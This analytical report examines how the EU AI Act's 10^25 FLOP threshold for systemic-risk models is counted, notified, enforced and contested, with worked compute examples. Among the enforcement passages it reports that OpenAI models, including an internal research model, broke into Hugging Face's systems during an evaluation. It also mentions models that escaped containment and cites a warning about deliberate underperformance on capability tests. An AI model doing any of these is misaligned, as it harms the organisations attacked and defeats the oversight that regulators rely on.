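The Commission excludes failed experiments from the count because it considers that they improve the model only through the lessons people learn from them. This exclusion can be large. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run of their larger model cost less than $450,000, while the whole project cost about $40 million, most of it for reusable research, engineering and experiments. Counting research would cover more well-funded developers, but they would have to divide each experiment's cost among all the models that later benefited from it.

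The exclusion for repeated calculations can change how a model is classified. Developers often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then recalculate them for the backward pass. Recalculating all of them adds another forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token. Pre-training the model with 100 billion parameters would then take 1.2 × 10^25 operations instead of 9 × 10^24. A developer using the hardware method must leave these repeated operations out of its utilisation figure.

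### Crossing 10^25 FLOP after pre-training

Pre-training leaves that model 10% below the upper threshold. Suppose the developer also used an earlier model of the same size to generate 2 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, counting discarded samples. The developer then trains the new model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In this stage, the model generates 1 trillion tokens and the developer trains it on each of them once. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six.

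| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.02 × 10^25 |

The last stage takes the model over the threshold, which a developer that estimated only pre-training compute would have missed. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate compute before the main run and keep monitoring it afterwards.

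Publishing the synthetic dataset would apparently change the result, because the developer would no longer have to count the compute used to generate it, and the total would fall to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Few companies would give valuable data to competitors for this reason alone, but one that already planned to release the data would benefit.

Stricter filtering has the opposite effect. If the developer wanted to keep 2 trillion tokens and accepted only one sample in ten, it would have to generate 20 trillion, which would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would rise to 1.38 × 10^25, even though the model was no larger and was trained on no more text. A model trained on carefully filtered data is therefore more likely to enter the upper class than one trained on everything its developer generated. This is consistent with the aim of measuring capability, since better data usually makes a better model.

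### A 30% margin of error

A provider may estimate training compute by any method if, in its "best judgement", the true amount is within 30% of the figure it reports. It must document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training ends.

The consultation paper was stricter, presuming approximations valid only if they changed the final result by less than 5%. That limit applied to simplifications, whereas the 30% margin covers the total error, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The final rule is still much easier to meet, and it provides some of the flexibility that the industry paper requested, arguing that no standard method exists.

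A provider that reports 10^25 FLOP may have used anything from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. In the worked example, an honest estimate could be as low as about 7.9 × 10^24, so the developer would not know that its model had crossed the threshold. A cautious developer might unnecessarily notify the Commission about a model that took only 7.2 × 10^24.

The margin does not allow a provider to leave out a stage that it knows about. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning together make up only 12% of the example's total, but a developer with records of both could hardly give 9 × 10^24, the total without them, as its best judgement. The draft's rule was arguably more lenient. Under it, the developer might have left out the synthetic data, just under 4% of the total, as a permitted approximation and stayed below the threshold.

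Providers can also choose the method that gives the lower figure. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates and proposed classifying models by the geometric mean. They found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a developer that gets 1.02 × 10^25 from one method could get 7.3 × 10^24 from the other. The Commission's approach means less work for providers but leaves the Commission without a routine way to spot an estimate that is too low.

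*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing law provides an independent technical check on the compute that developers report. The Commission can demand a provider's documentation, but the underlying records are the provider's own. This matters most for models near the threshold, because a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP belongs in the systemic-risk class under any reasonable counting method.

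### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In its April 2025 consultation paper, the AI Office assumed that pre-training accounted for the "vast majority" of cumulative compute in the most advanced models, though pre-training's share was already falling. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 20% of its total compute after pre-training.

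Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much a developer can now do after the original pre-training. Their larger model builds on Qwen3.5, which another company had already trained. They trained it further, including with reinforcement learning, and report that it performs competitively with recent frontier models. The final run took three weeks on a cluster of no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. Separate rules apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

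The annex doesn't mention the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning. This compute almost certainly belongs in the cumulative count, because the text contributes to the model's capabilities and closely resembles private synthetic data. Leaving it out would reduce the total in the worked example to exactly 10^25 FLOP, which is not "greater than" the threshold. The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score the generated text, but doesn't explain how to treat the compute used to run them. Under the general rule, that compute should count too.

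It is less clear whether generating attempts counts toward the 10^23 test, since it may or may not contribute "directly" to parameter updates. Erben and colleagues define their own count in nearly the same words and include such generation when it depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took 10^11, so counting the training alone would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The Commission should adopt their reading explicitly, because a small model that learns mostly by reinforcement could otherwise appear far below 10^23.

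Reinforcement learning also makes the 6 · P · D formula less useful. The developer may generate many attempts and train on only some of them, and reasoning models produce long texts, for which the formula is least accurate. The hardware method still works if the developer has recorded its chip use.

When a student model is distilled from a parent model, the Commission counts the compute used to generate the student's training text privately, but not the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a company trains a student with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, generated privately by a dense parent with 200 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the text takes 4 × 10^24, so the cumulative count is 4.6 × 10^24. If the parent was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its own training took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the student far above the threshold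 if it were included.

The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion. The best argument for it is that nobody can say how much of the parent's training the student has inherited, and counting all of it would treat even a weak student as equal to its parent. But the exclusion makes the count a poor guide to what a good student can do.

A provider that distils its own model may not benefit from the exclusion. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of its lifecycle, and names distillation as one technique that makes a model's boundaries hard to draw. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a note on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the original model's compute counts for distilled versions, so they remain general-purpose models if the original was one. That is plausible when a company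 distils its own model, but hard to reconcile with the annex when another company trains the distilled version. The exclusion therefore probably helps companies that distil another provider's model more than it helps the developers of the largest models.

### Computation after release

Reasoning models can improve their answers by generating long chains of intermediate steps for each question. The compute this takes once the model is in use does not count, because recital 111 covers only activities before deployment. The consultation paper also expressly excluded scaffolding, the software that helps a finished model use tools or work through a task in steps. Erben and colleagues leave such techniques out because downstream companies adopt them, while the threshold is aimed at model developers.

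*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing compute threshold, European or American, attaches duties to such use. It cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching advanced capabilities with training compute below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using more computation to produce each answer. The annex covers the first three reasonably well when a single company does all the work, because it counts both fine-tuning and the earlier training of any weights that the developer reuses or expands.

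The computation a model uses to answer questions does not count toward the threshold. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and let the model reason at length over every question without crossing it. To classify such a model as posing systemic risk, the Commission would have to rely on evidence of its capabilities or impact.

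## When a developer must notify the Commission

Under Article 52(1) of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission when its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. The notice is due within two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met", so it can fall due during training or even before training starts.

Recital 112 explains that a provider can know beforehand that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, because large training runs take planning and chips have to be reserved in advance. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider therefore estimates the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider must keep track of used and expected compute throughout the model's development, and notify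 the Commission once it can foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold.

Under the European Commission's earlier consultation paper, providers would have had to estimate only their pre-training compute at the start, because the AI Office thought they might not yet know how much the later stages would take. They would still have had to monitor the total later and notify the Commission if they expected it to pass the threshold. The final text therefore makes some notices due earlier without adding any models to the class. The change affects models whose pre-training compute is below 10^25 FLOP but whose total is not. If later stages take 20% of the total, as Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-R1, these are models with between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. If later stages took half, the range would start at 5 × 10^24.

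The start of the two-week period is not entirely clear. A company that finishes its estimate the day before training could wait until the thirteenth day of the run to notify. But if it reserved the chips six months earlier for a run of that size, it arguably knew then that the model would cross the threshold. Recital 112 supports the earlier date, but the Commission doesn't address this case.

The guidelines also interpret the duty more narrowly than the Act's wording. Article 52(1) refers to high-impact capabilities, regardless of how a model acquired them. The Commission ties notification to events that create a legal presumption of such capabilities, and a footnote lists only two: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and another company making a large modification to a model already in the systemic-risk class. Under the guidelines, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the most advanced models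 available enters the class as soon as it has those capabilities, but its provider has no evident duty to report it. This is defensible in practice because a company can check its training compute against a fixed threshold, whereas comparing its model with the most advanced ones means testing competitors' models too. But the Commission then has to find the most compute-efficient models itself.

### The contents of a notice and the penalty for silence

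A notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The provider may also argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. Unless it does so, the Commission does not ask for test results, a release date or a description of the model's capabilities, so a company that keeps proper records could probably prepare a basic notice in a day.

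Two significant figures suggest too much precision for an estimate with a 30% margin of error. Rounding also causes a small problem at the threshold, because the model in the earlier worked example, at 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, would appear in a notice as 1.0 × 10^25, which is not above the threshold.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as systemic-risk itself and fine the provider. The heavier duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, whereas for a model designated because of its capabilities or impact, they start on the day the Commission informs the provider. This earlier start may matter more than the fine for the missing notice. A company that crossed the threshold in February and stayed silent until the Commission found out in November would have to answer for nine months of missing risk assessments and any serious incidents it had not reported.

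The Commission expected any company that had trained, was training or was planning to train a systemic-risk model for later release to notify it by 16 August 2025, two weeks after Chapter V began to apply. It has said that it will direct its fines at providers that were not fully compliant when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, which suggests that a company that notified late, but before then, is unlikely to be fined for the delay.

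### A model and its later versions

Developers often keep training a model after its first release and publish the results as new versions. The Commission needed a rule for when this creates a new model, because providers must document each model and assess its risks. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider then does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, before or after release.

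The consultation paper separated "distinct models" from new versions of an existing model. A provider's own modification could produce a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold, which at the time meant about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the basic duties and 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission dropped this test for original providers, who now keep one set of documentation up to date for each model. A single notice presumably covers every later version.

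The rule also works against providers, because each further round of training adds to the same total, even if the company gives the next version a new name. The Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle, so it evidently counts training done after the first release. A provider might object that recital 111 counts only activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission's reading is reasonable, because the training behind an update takes place before anyone deploys that update.

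It is less clear whether a second large pre-training run by the same company starts a distinct model. The draft guidelines treated it that way, but the final text has no such sentence. A company that continued pre-training an old model on ten times as much data could argue that it still had the same model. The Commission could reply that the second run fits its definition of a large pre-training run at least as well as the first.

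### Crossing the threshold late

The worked example from the previous section illustrates the possible timing. Suppose the developer first plans only the synthetic data generation and pre-training, which total 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and later adds the reinforcement learning, spread evenly over 20 days.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Expected total (FLOP) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Developer makes its first estimate | 9.4 × 10^24 | No notice due, monitoring required |
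| 8 March | Pre-training starts | 9.4 × 10^24 | Lifecycle begins |
| 3 April | Pre-training ends | 9.4 × 10^24 | None |
| 10 May | Developer decides to add reinforcement learning | 1.02 × 10^25 | Two-week period starts |
| 24 May | – | 1.02 × 10^25 | Last day to notify |
| 1 June | Reinforcement learning starts | 1.02 × 10^25 | None |
| 16 June | Compute used so far passes 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties apply |
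| 1 July | Release | 1.02 × 10^25 | Duties continue |

If the developer had planned the reinforcement learning from the start, its estimate on 1 March would have been 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and its notice would have been due by 15 March, ten weeks earlier. Companies that plan in detail therefore report sooner than companies that decide as they go. The later notice probably does little harm in this example, because the Commission still learns of the model more than five weeks before release.

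The start date of the heavier duties is a bigger problem. The Commission wants providers to assess systemic risk throughout the lifecycle, starting with pre-training. Yet it also writes that the duties apply from when the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, which in this example happens ten weeks after pre-training ended. The guidelines don't explain what a developer must do after it notifies the Commission but before the model crosses the threshold. A cautious developer would start its risk assessment when it notifies the Commission, because it will need one within weeks.

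### Models released before August 2025

Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission applies this deadline to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Because the Commission interprets a single model broadly, the later deadline can also cover quite new versions of an older model.

Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, then trained it with another 4 × 10^24 in 2026 and released the result. The total is 1.3 × 10^25, but on the wording of the guidelines the result still counts as the model released in June 2025. The provider would have until August 2027 to meet the systemic-risk duties, apparently including the duty to notify. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would have presumed that the result was a distinct model, because the extra training exceeded a third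 of the 10^25 threshold. A distinct model would have been very unlikely to qualify for the August 2027 deadline.

This change narrowed coverage more than any other change to the notification rules, though only until August 2027. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of other companies. An outside company that did the same training would have used more than a third of the original compute and probably become the provider of a new model, with duties from the start. The Commission ordinarily has a good reason to treat original providers differently, because they are already responsible for the whole model and gain little from a second set of documents. That reason doesn't apply during the transition, when the original provider does not yet have to comply. A court might also doubt that Article 111(3), which covers models on the market before a certain date, protects a version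 that only became available a year later.

Two further concessions ease providers' duties but don't remove any model from the systemic-risk class. Providers of older models need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" material where this is impossible for past training, or where the necessary information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. They must disclose and justify any such gaps. The Commission also promises particular consideration for companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, which helps newcomers because they have less experience with the required testing than companies already above the threshold.

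### Models that never leave the company

Chapter V applies only if a provider places a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples include downloads, access through a programming interface, installation on a customer's computers, and a chatbot or mobile app that contains the model. The final guidelines add an example that was not in the draft, a model that a company uses for internal processes, if those processes are essential for a product or service it provides to others or affect people's rights in the EU.

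That entry follows recital 97, which exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and nobody's rights are affected. The recital adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission treats this as a third condition in its questions and answers, so the exemption covers only models not classed as systemic-risk. The guidelines' list of examples omits that condition.

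| Use of an unreleased model in the EU | Ordinary general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff summarise internal documents with it | Exempt | Duties apply, on the Commission's reading |
| It runs part of a service for customers | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| It screens job applicants | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| The company only tests it | Probably outside the Act | Disputed |

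In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš (2026) discusses the case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases.

Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act can cover a model used only inside the company that developed it. Article 2 applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market, and it mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems. But Pistillo points out that a model is of little use inside a company until someone connects it to tools, data and computers, which makes it part of an AI system. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the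 company's own use in the EU. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. The provider's duties would then begin, while a model that nobody has built into a system would remain outside the Act.

He adds that any other reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the strongest ones. This is a good point about the law's purpose, but his argument needs a link between internal use and the market, and that link is in a recital, not in the Act's articles. Recitals can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on the same principle to reject a broad reading of another recital, on scientific research. A company could use it against him by arguing that "supply" on a market requires someone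 outside the company to receive the model.

The Act also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim this for a model that only helps its researchers build other models. Pistillo considers the exemption narrow, because recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. He draws a comparison with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes controlled experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year from work to develop products or improve production. By analogy, a model that helps build the next commercial model serves product development. However, he also notes that EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, which favours the companies.

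These arguments are hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI's models were undergoing an evaluation, and Pistillo accepts that research, testing and development before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act. The duties would be easier to establish if OpenAI's staff were also using the research model for their daily work. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. The notification does not show how OpenAI classifies the internal model, because its flagship model Sol also took part, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

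The argument also may not apply to a model used only outside the EU, for example by staff in California, because the definition of putting a system into service requires use in the EU. Pistillo points to another provision, which covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but that provision applies to systems, while the duties in Chapter V apply to providers of models.

The gap in notification is smaller than this dispute suggests, because many in-house models are early forms of models that the company later sells. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Under the lifecycle rule, the early and released forms are the same model, so a developer that plans to release it must notify on the usual schedule. The question of whether the company is a provider at all arises only for a model that it never intends to release in any form.

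A company may keep a large parent model private and use it to train smaller models that it sells. The Commission does not count the parent's training towards the smaller model's total, so if the parent also fell outside the Act, the company would avoid the heavier duties for both models. The entry on internal processes could prevent this, because generating a commercial model's training data is arguably essential to providing that model, and the Commission should state this explicitly.

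### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission still prefers dialogue to formal enforcement. It explains in an online FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, that the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers of the most advanced models since 2025 and will use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, infers that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for each class.

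Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the companies that received requests for this information, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data, how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

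The Commission can use these requests to check whether companies are meeting their duties and to look for models that nobody has reported. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched complaint and whistleblower tools, which give the Commission another way to find such models. An employee who knows how long a training run lasted and how many chips it used could estimate its compute and expose a missing notice.

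The AI Office has few people to follow such leads. Stan reported in July that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that two units, one for compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, have 71 staff combined, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. If the Commission filled every new post, the two units would have about 111 staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The news site Forkast gives a total of about 165 after the recruitment, but that figure covers the whole AI Office, so it doesn't show that the Commission has met the target. In October, Uuk (2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in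 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The Commission needs few staff to receive notices, since few companies train models of this size. Checking the notices is harder because it requires people who can reconstruct a training run from a company's records and recognise when a stage is missing.

The Commission has disclosed little about the notices. Its enforcement FAQ confirms that the AI Office has "received information" from providers since 2025, but gives no number of notifications and names no company. The extra questions on Article 55 show that the AI Office has decided which providers it considers to have systemic-risk models. Outsiders cannot tell from the requests whether it learned of those models from notices or from its own inquiries. They cannot even identify the models without the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish.

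## Entering or leaving the systemic-risk class despite the number

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue to the Commission that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as systemic-risk. Its publications up to early December 2026 show no such designation and no case in which it accepted a provider's arguments.

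### Arguing a model out of the class

Under Article 52(2), the provider may include with its notice arguments that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. The simplest argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider.

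The provider should submit benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts, which might come from extrapolating from smaller training runs (a scaling analysis). The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, the tools it will use and its context length (how much text it can take in at once). A company that can afford a training run of this size already keeps most of these records, so the evidence should be fairly easy to gather.

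The standard of proof is harder to meet. The Commission will ask whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Under that wording, the provider need not disprove the presumption completely, but a close case will probably fail. Article 52(3) is stricter because it refers to a provider that "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. A careful company would prepare for that test.

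A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that they create no systemic risk. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist but gives no example. It rules out arguments based on safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because the underlying model still poses risks that someone must keep assessing and mitigating. This is sensible, because if good safeguards took a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. The provider can still count safeguards towards its duties under Article 55.

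Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The heavier duties continue in the meantime, and the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* sets no deadline for a decision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives companies facing a fine at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, but it covers only model evaluations and fines.

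If the Commission accepts the arguments, the heavier duties end on the day it informs the provider. They still apply from the day the model crossed the threshold until then, so a provider that skipped its risk assessment while it waited could apparently still be fined.

The timing of the notice makes it hard for a provider to supply good evidence. A provider that plans carefully must notify before training, when it has only forecasts. If the Commission accepted those forecasts quickly, the heavier duties would never start, because they apply only once the model's compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A provider that decides late to extend its training can submit test results, but its duties may begin within weeks. Article 52(2) mentions only arguments presented with the notification, and the Commission does not say whether a provider can add results later.

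### A standard that moves with the frontier

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models". The European Commission concludes that the term does not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities" and will compare each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. In its questions and answers, the Commission also links systemic risk to the leading models "at any given point in time".

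The 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it by delegated act. As the leading models improve, more new models will cross the threshold without coming near the frontier. GPT-4, which was above the threshold, was probably the most capable model when the negotiators chose the figure. A company that trained an equally capable model with the same compute today would have to notify the Commission, but it would have a strong argument that its model was no longer among the most advanced.

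How much this helps a developer depends on when its model fell behind.

| Model | Procedure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far behind the leaders | Arguments with the notice | Good chance of leaving the class |
| New, 8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly behind the leaders | Arguments with the notice | Stays in the class |
| Among the leaders when notified, far behind two years later | None in Article 52 | Probably stays in the class |
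| Designated below 10^25 FLOP, far behind two years later | Request for reassessment | Reasonable chance of leaving the class |

The procedure therefore suits developers that reach 10^25 FLOP long after the leading developers have passed it. It is much less useful to a company whose once-leading model has been overtaken. The model's training compute never falls, so the presumption remains, and Article 52 provides no later opportunity to rebut it. The company could still argue that its model has left the class automatically because it no longer matches the most advanced models.

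A company is better off if the Commission designated its model on the basis of capabilities or impact. It can request a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after each decision that maintains the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess. Progress by competitors would arguably count as a new reason. Oddly, the provider of a model below the threshold has this option, but the provider of an equally outdated model above it does not. The Commission could reduce the problem by announcing that it will consider late requests from providers of notified models.

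Even for a new model, the Commission does not explain how far behind the leading models it must be to leave the systemic-risk class. The Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but this will become a weaker sign of how the model compares with the leaders as their developers use more compute. If the largest models were trained with 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would have used five times the threshold but only a twentieth of the leaders' compute. Comparing the model's compute directly with theirs would be more informative, and the guidelines allow this.

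Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a more definite test in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. A developer would run its model on several benchmarks, including sets of difficult science, mathematics and programming problems, but could skip the rest if the model performed poorly on individual ones. The regulator would combine the results into one weighted score and compare it with the score of a reference model. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few underlying factors behind many correlated scores. Earlier research cited in the study found that three such factors explained 97% of the variation in language models' results.

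Which models could leave the class depends largely on the reference model they are compared with. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as an illustration and leave the choice to the regulator. If the Commission kept GPT-4o as the reference today, few new models above 10^25 FLOP would score low enough to leave. If it used the best model of the past six months, most developers behind the top few might get their models out of the class. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference every six months. This fits the moving standard, but it would make it hard for a company to predict, before a long training run, which reference its model will be compared with.

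The study also warns that companies may deliberately underperform on the tests. But developers advertise high scores, as FIZ Karlsruhe observes, and a company would find it awkward to tell the Commission that its model is mediocre while telling customers that it is among the best. Customers might find out, because once the Commission publishes its list of systemic-risk models, outsiders could infer from a large model's absence that its provider had argued it out of the class.

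### What contesting costs and saves

Preparing a serious challenge probably takes engineers and lawyers several weeks, which costs little compared with a training run of this size. The provider must also comply with Article 55 until it receives an answer, and that costs more. If the decision comes after release, the provider will already have evaluated the model, assessed its risks and secured its servers, so a successful challenge saves only the cost of continuing that work.

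After the Commission accepts a challenge, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that its information was substantially wrong or incomplete. Further training could clearly be such a change. So could connecting the model to new tools or extending its context length, since the Commission asks about both when it assesses a challenge. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds.

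Open-source developers have more to gain than other providers from leaving the systemic-risk class, because their exemption from parts of Article 53 does not cover models in that class. Leaving could therefore free them from those parts as well as from Article 55, while other providers would still have to meet all of Article 53.

A model probably should not leave the class merely because others have overtaken it. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model appears, and Hacker and colleagues point out that the same is true of manipulation, discrimination and false output. The best counterargument is that an outdated model adds little danger once stronger ones are available, but this holds only if the stronger models are as easy to misuse. An old model without safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than a new one with good safeguards. The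 fault lies mainly in the Act, whose definition the Commission's reading follows closely.

### Designation below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists seven criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for "an overall assessment" of them. A model therefore need not meet all seven, and meeting one may not be enough.

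| Criterion in Annex XIII | Models below 10^25 FLOP that it could help to bring in |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Very large mixture-of-experts models |
| Quality or size of the training data | Small models trained on unusually good data |
| Training compute, or training cost, time or energy | Models just below the threshold |
| Types of input and output, such as biological sequences | Models with scientific abilities |
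| Benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Distilled models and models that carry out long tasks |
| Impact on the EU market through reach | Models that many businesses use |
| Number of registered end-users | Popular chatbots |

The Commission could use designation to correct the main gaps in the compute count. If the distilled model in the earlier example, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, matched the leading models on benchmarks, the Commission could designate it once it had found the model.

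The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption covers only one of the seven criteria, so reaching 10,000 users does not by itself put a model in the class. But the number is low, and "made available to" may not require that anyone use the model. A cloud company with 10,000 registered business customers in the EU could arguably meet the test for every model in its catalogue as soon as it added the model.

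In another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) suggest treating reach as relevant only when a model has millions of users. They would count the people who interact with a model directly each month, through both chat interfaces and APIs. Counting only developers would miss most users, since one developer's app may serve thousands of people. Large providers would report monthly figures, but they leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require this. The Commission can demand information from individual providers, which is probably enough to designate a single model but a poor way to monitor the whole market.

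According to Röttger and colleagues, wide use creates risks of its own. A chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias has little effect on any one person, but it could gradually shift public opinion if millions of people use it. They consider these harms less severe than those from frontier capabilities but almost certainly already happening. They caution that a test based only on reach would impose duties on more companies and could divert attention from the most capable models.

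Designating a weak but popular model would also be open to legal challenge. Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", which supports designation based on reach, but Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A provider could argue that bias in an ordinary chatbot falls outside that definition however many people use it. Hacker and colleagues similarly object that the criteria in Annex XIII remain tied to the most advanced models. A designation would be easier to defend if the Commission based it mainly on capabilities and used reach as supporting evidence.

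### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that a simple majority of members can issue an alert if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. To gather evidence, a third of the members can authorise a request that the Commission obtain documents from a provider, though the AI Office can refuse.

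The Commission does not have to designate a model when the panel issues an alert. The panel mainly contributes expertise that the small AI Office may lack, but the Commission would find it difficult to ignore a reasoned alert from a majority of the panel's members.

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on these alerts to monitor models until it gained full enforcement powers in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of the twelve months before August 2026.

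The experts have since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. The European Commission's notice of 25 November 2026, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions no alerts. It reports that members were still discussing the scope of their first work, which includes biological and chemical risks. Marius Hobbhahn, an author of the benchmark proposal, is on the panel, so it has relevant expertise if the Commission asks it to judge whether a model is among the most advanced.

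### The case of ESM3

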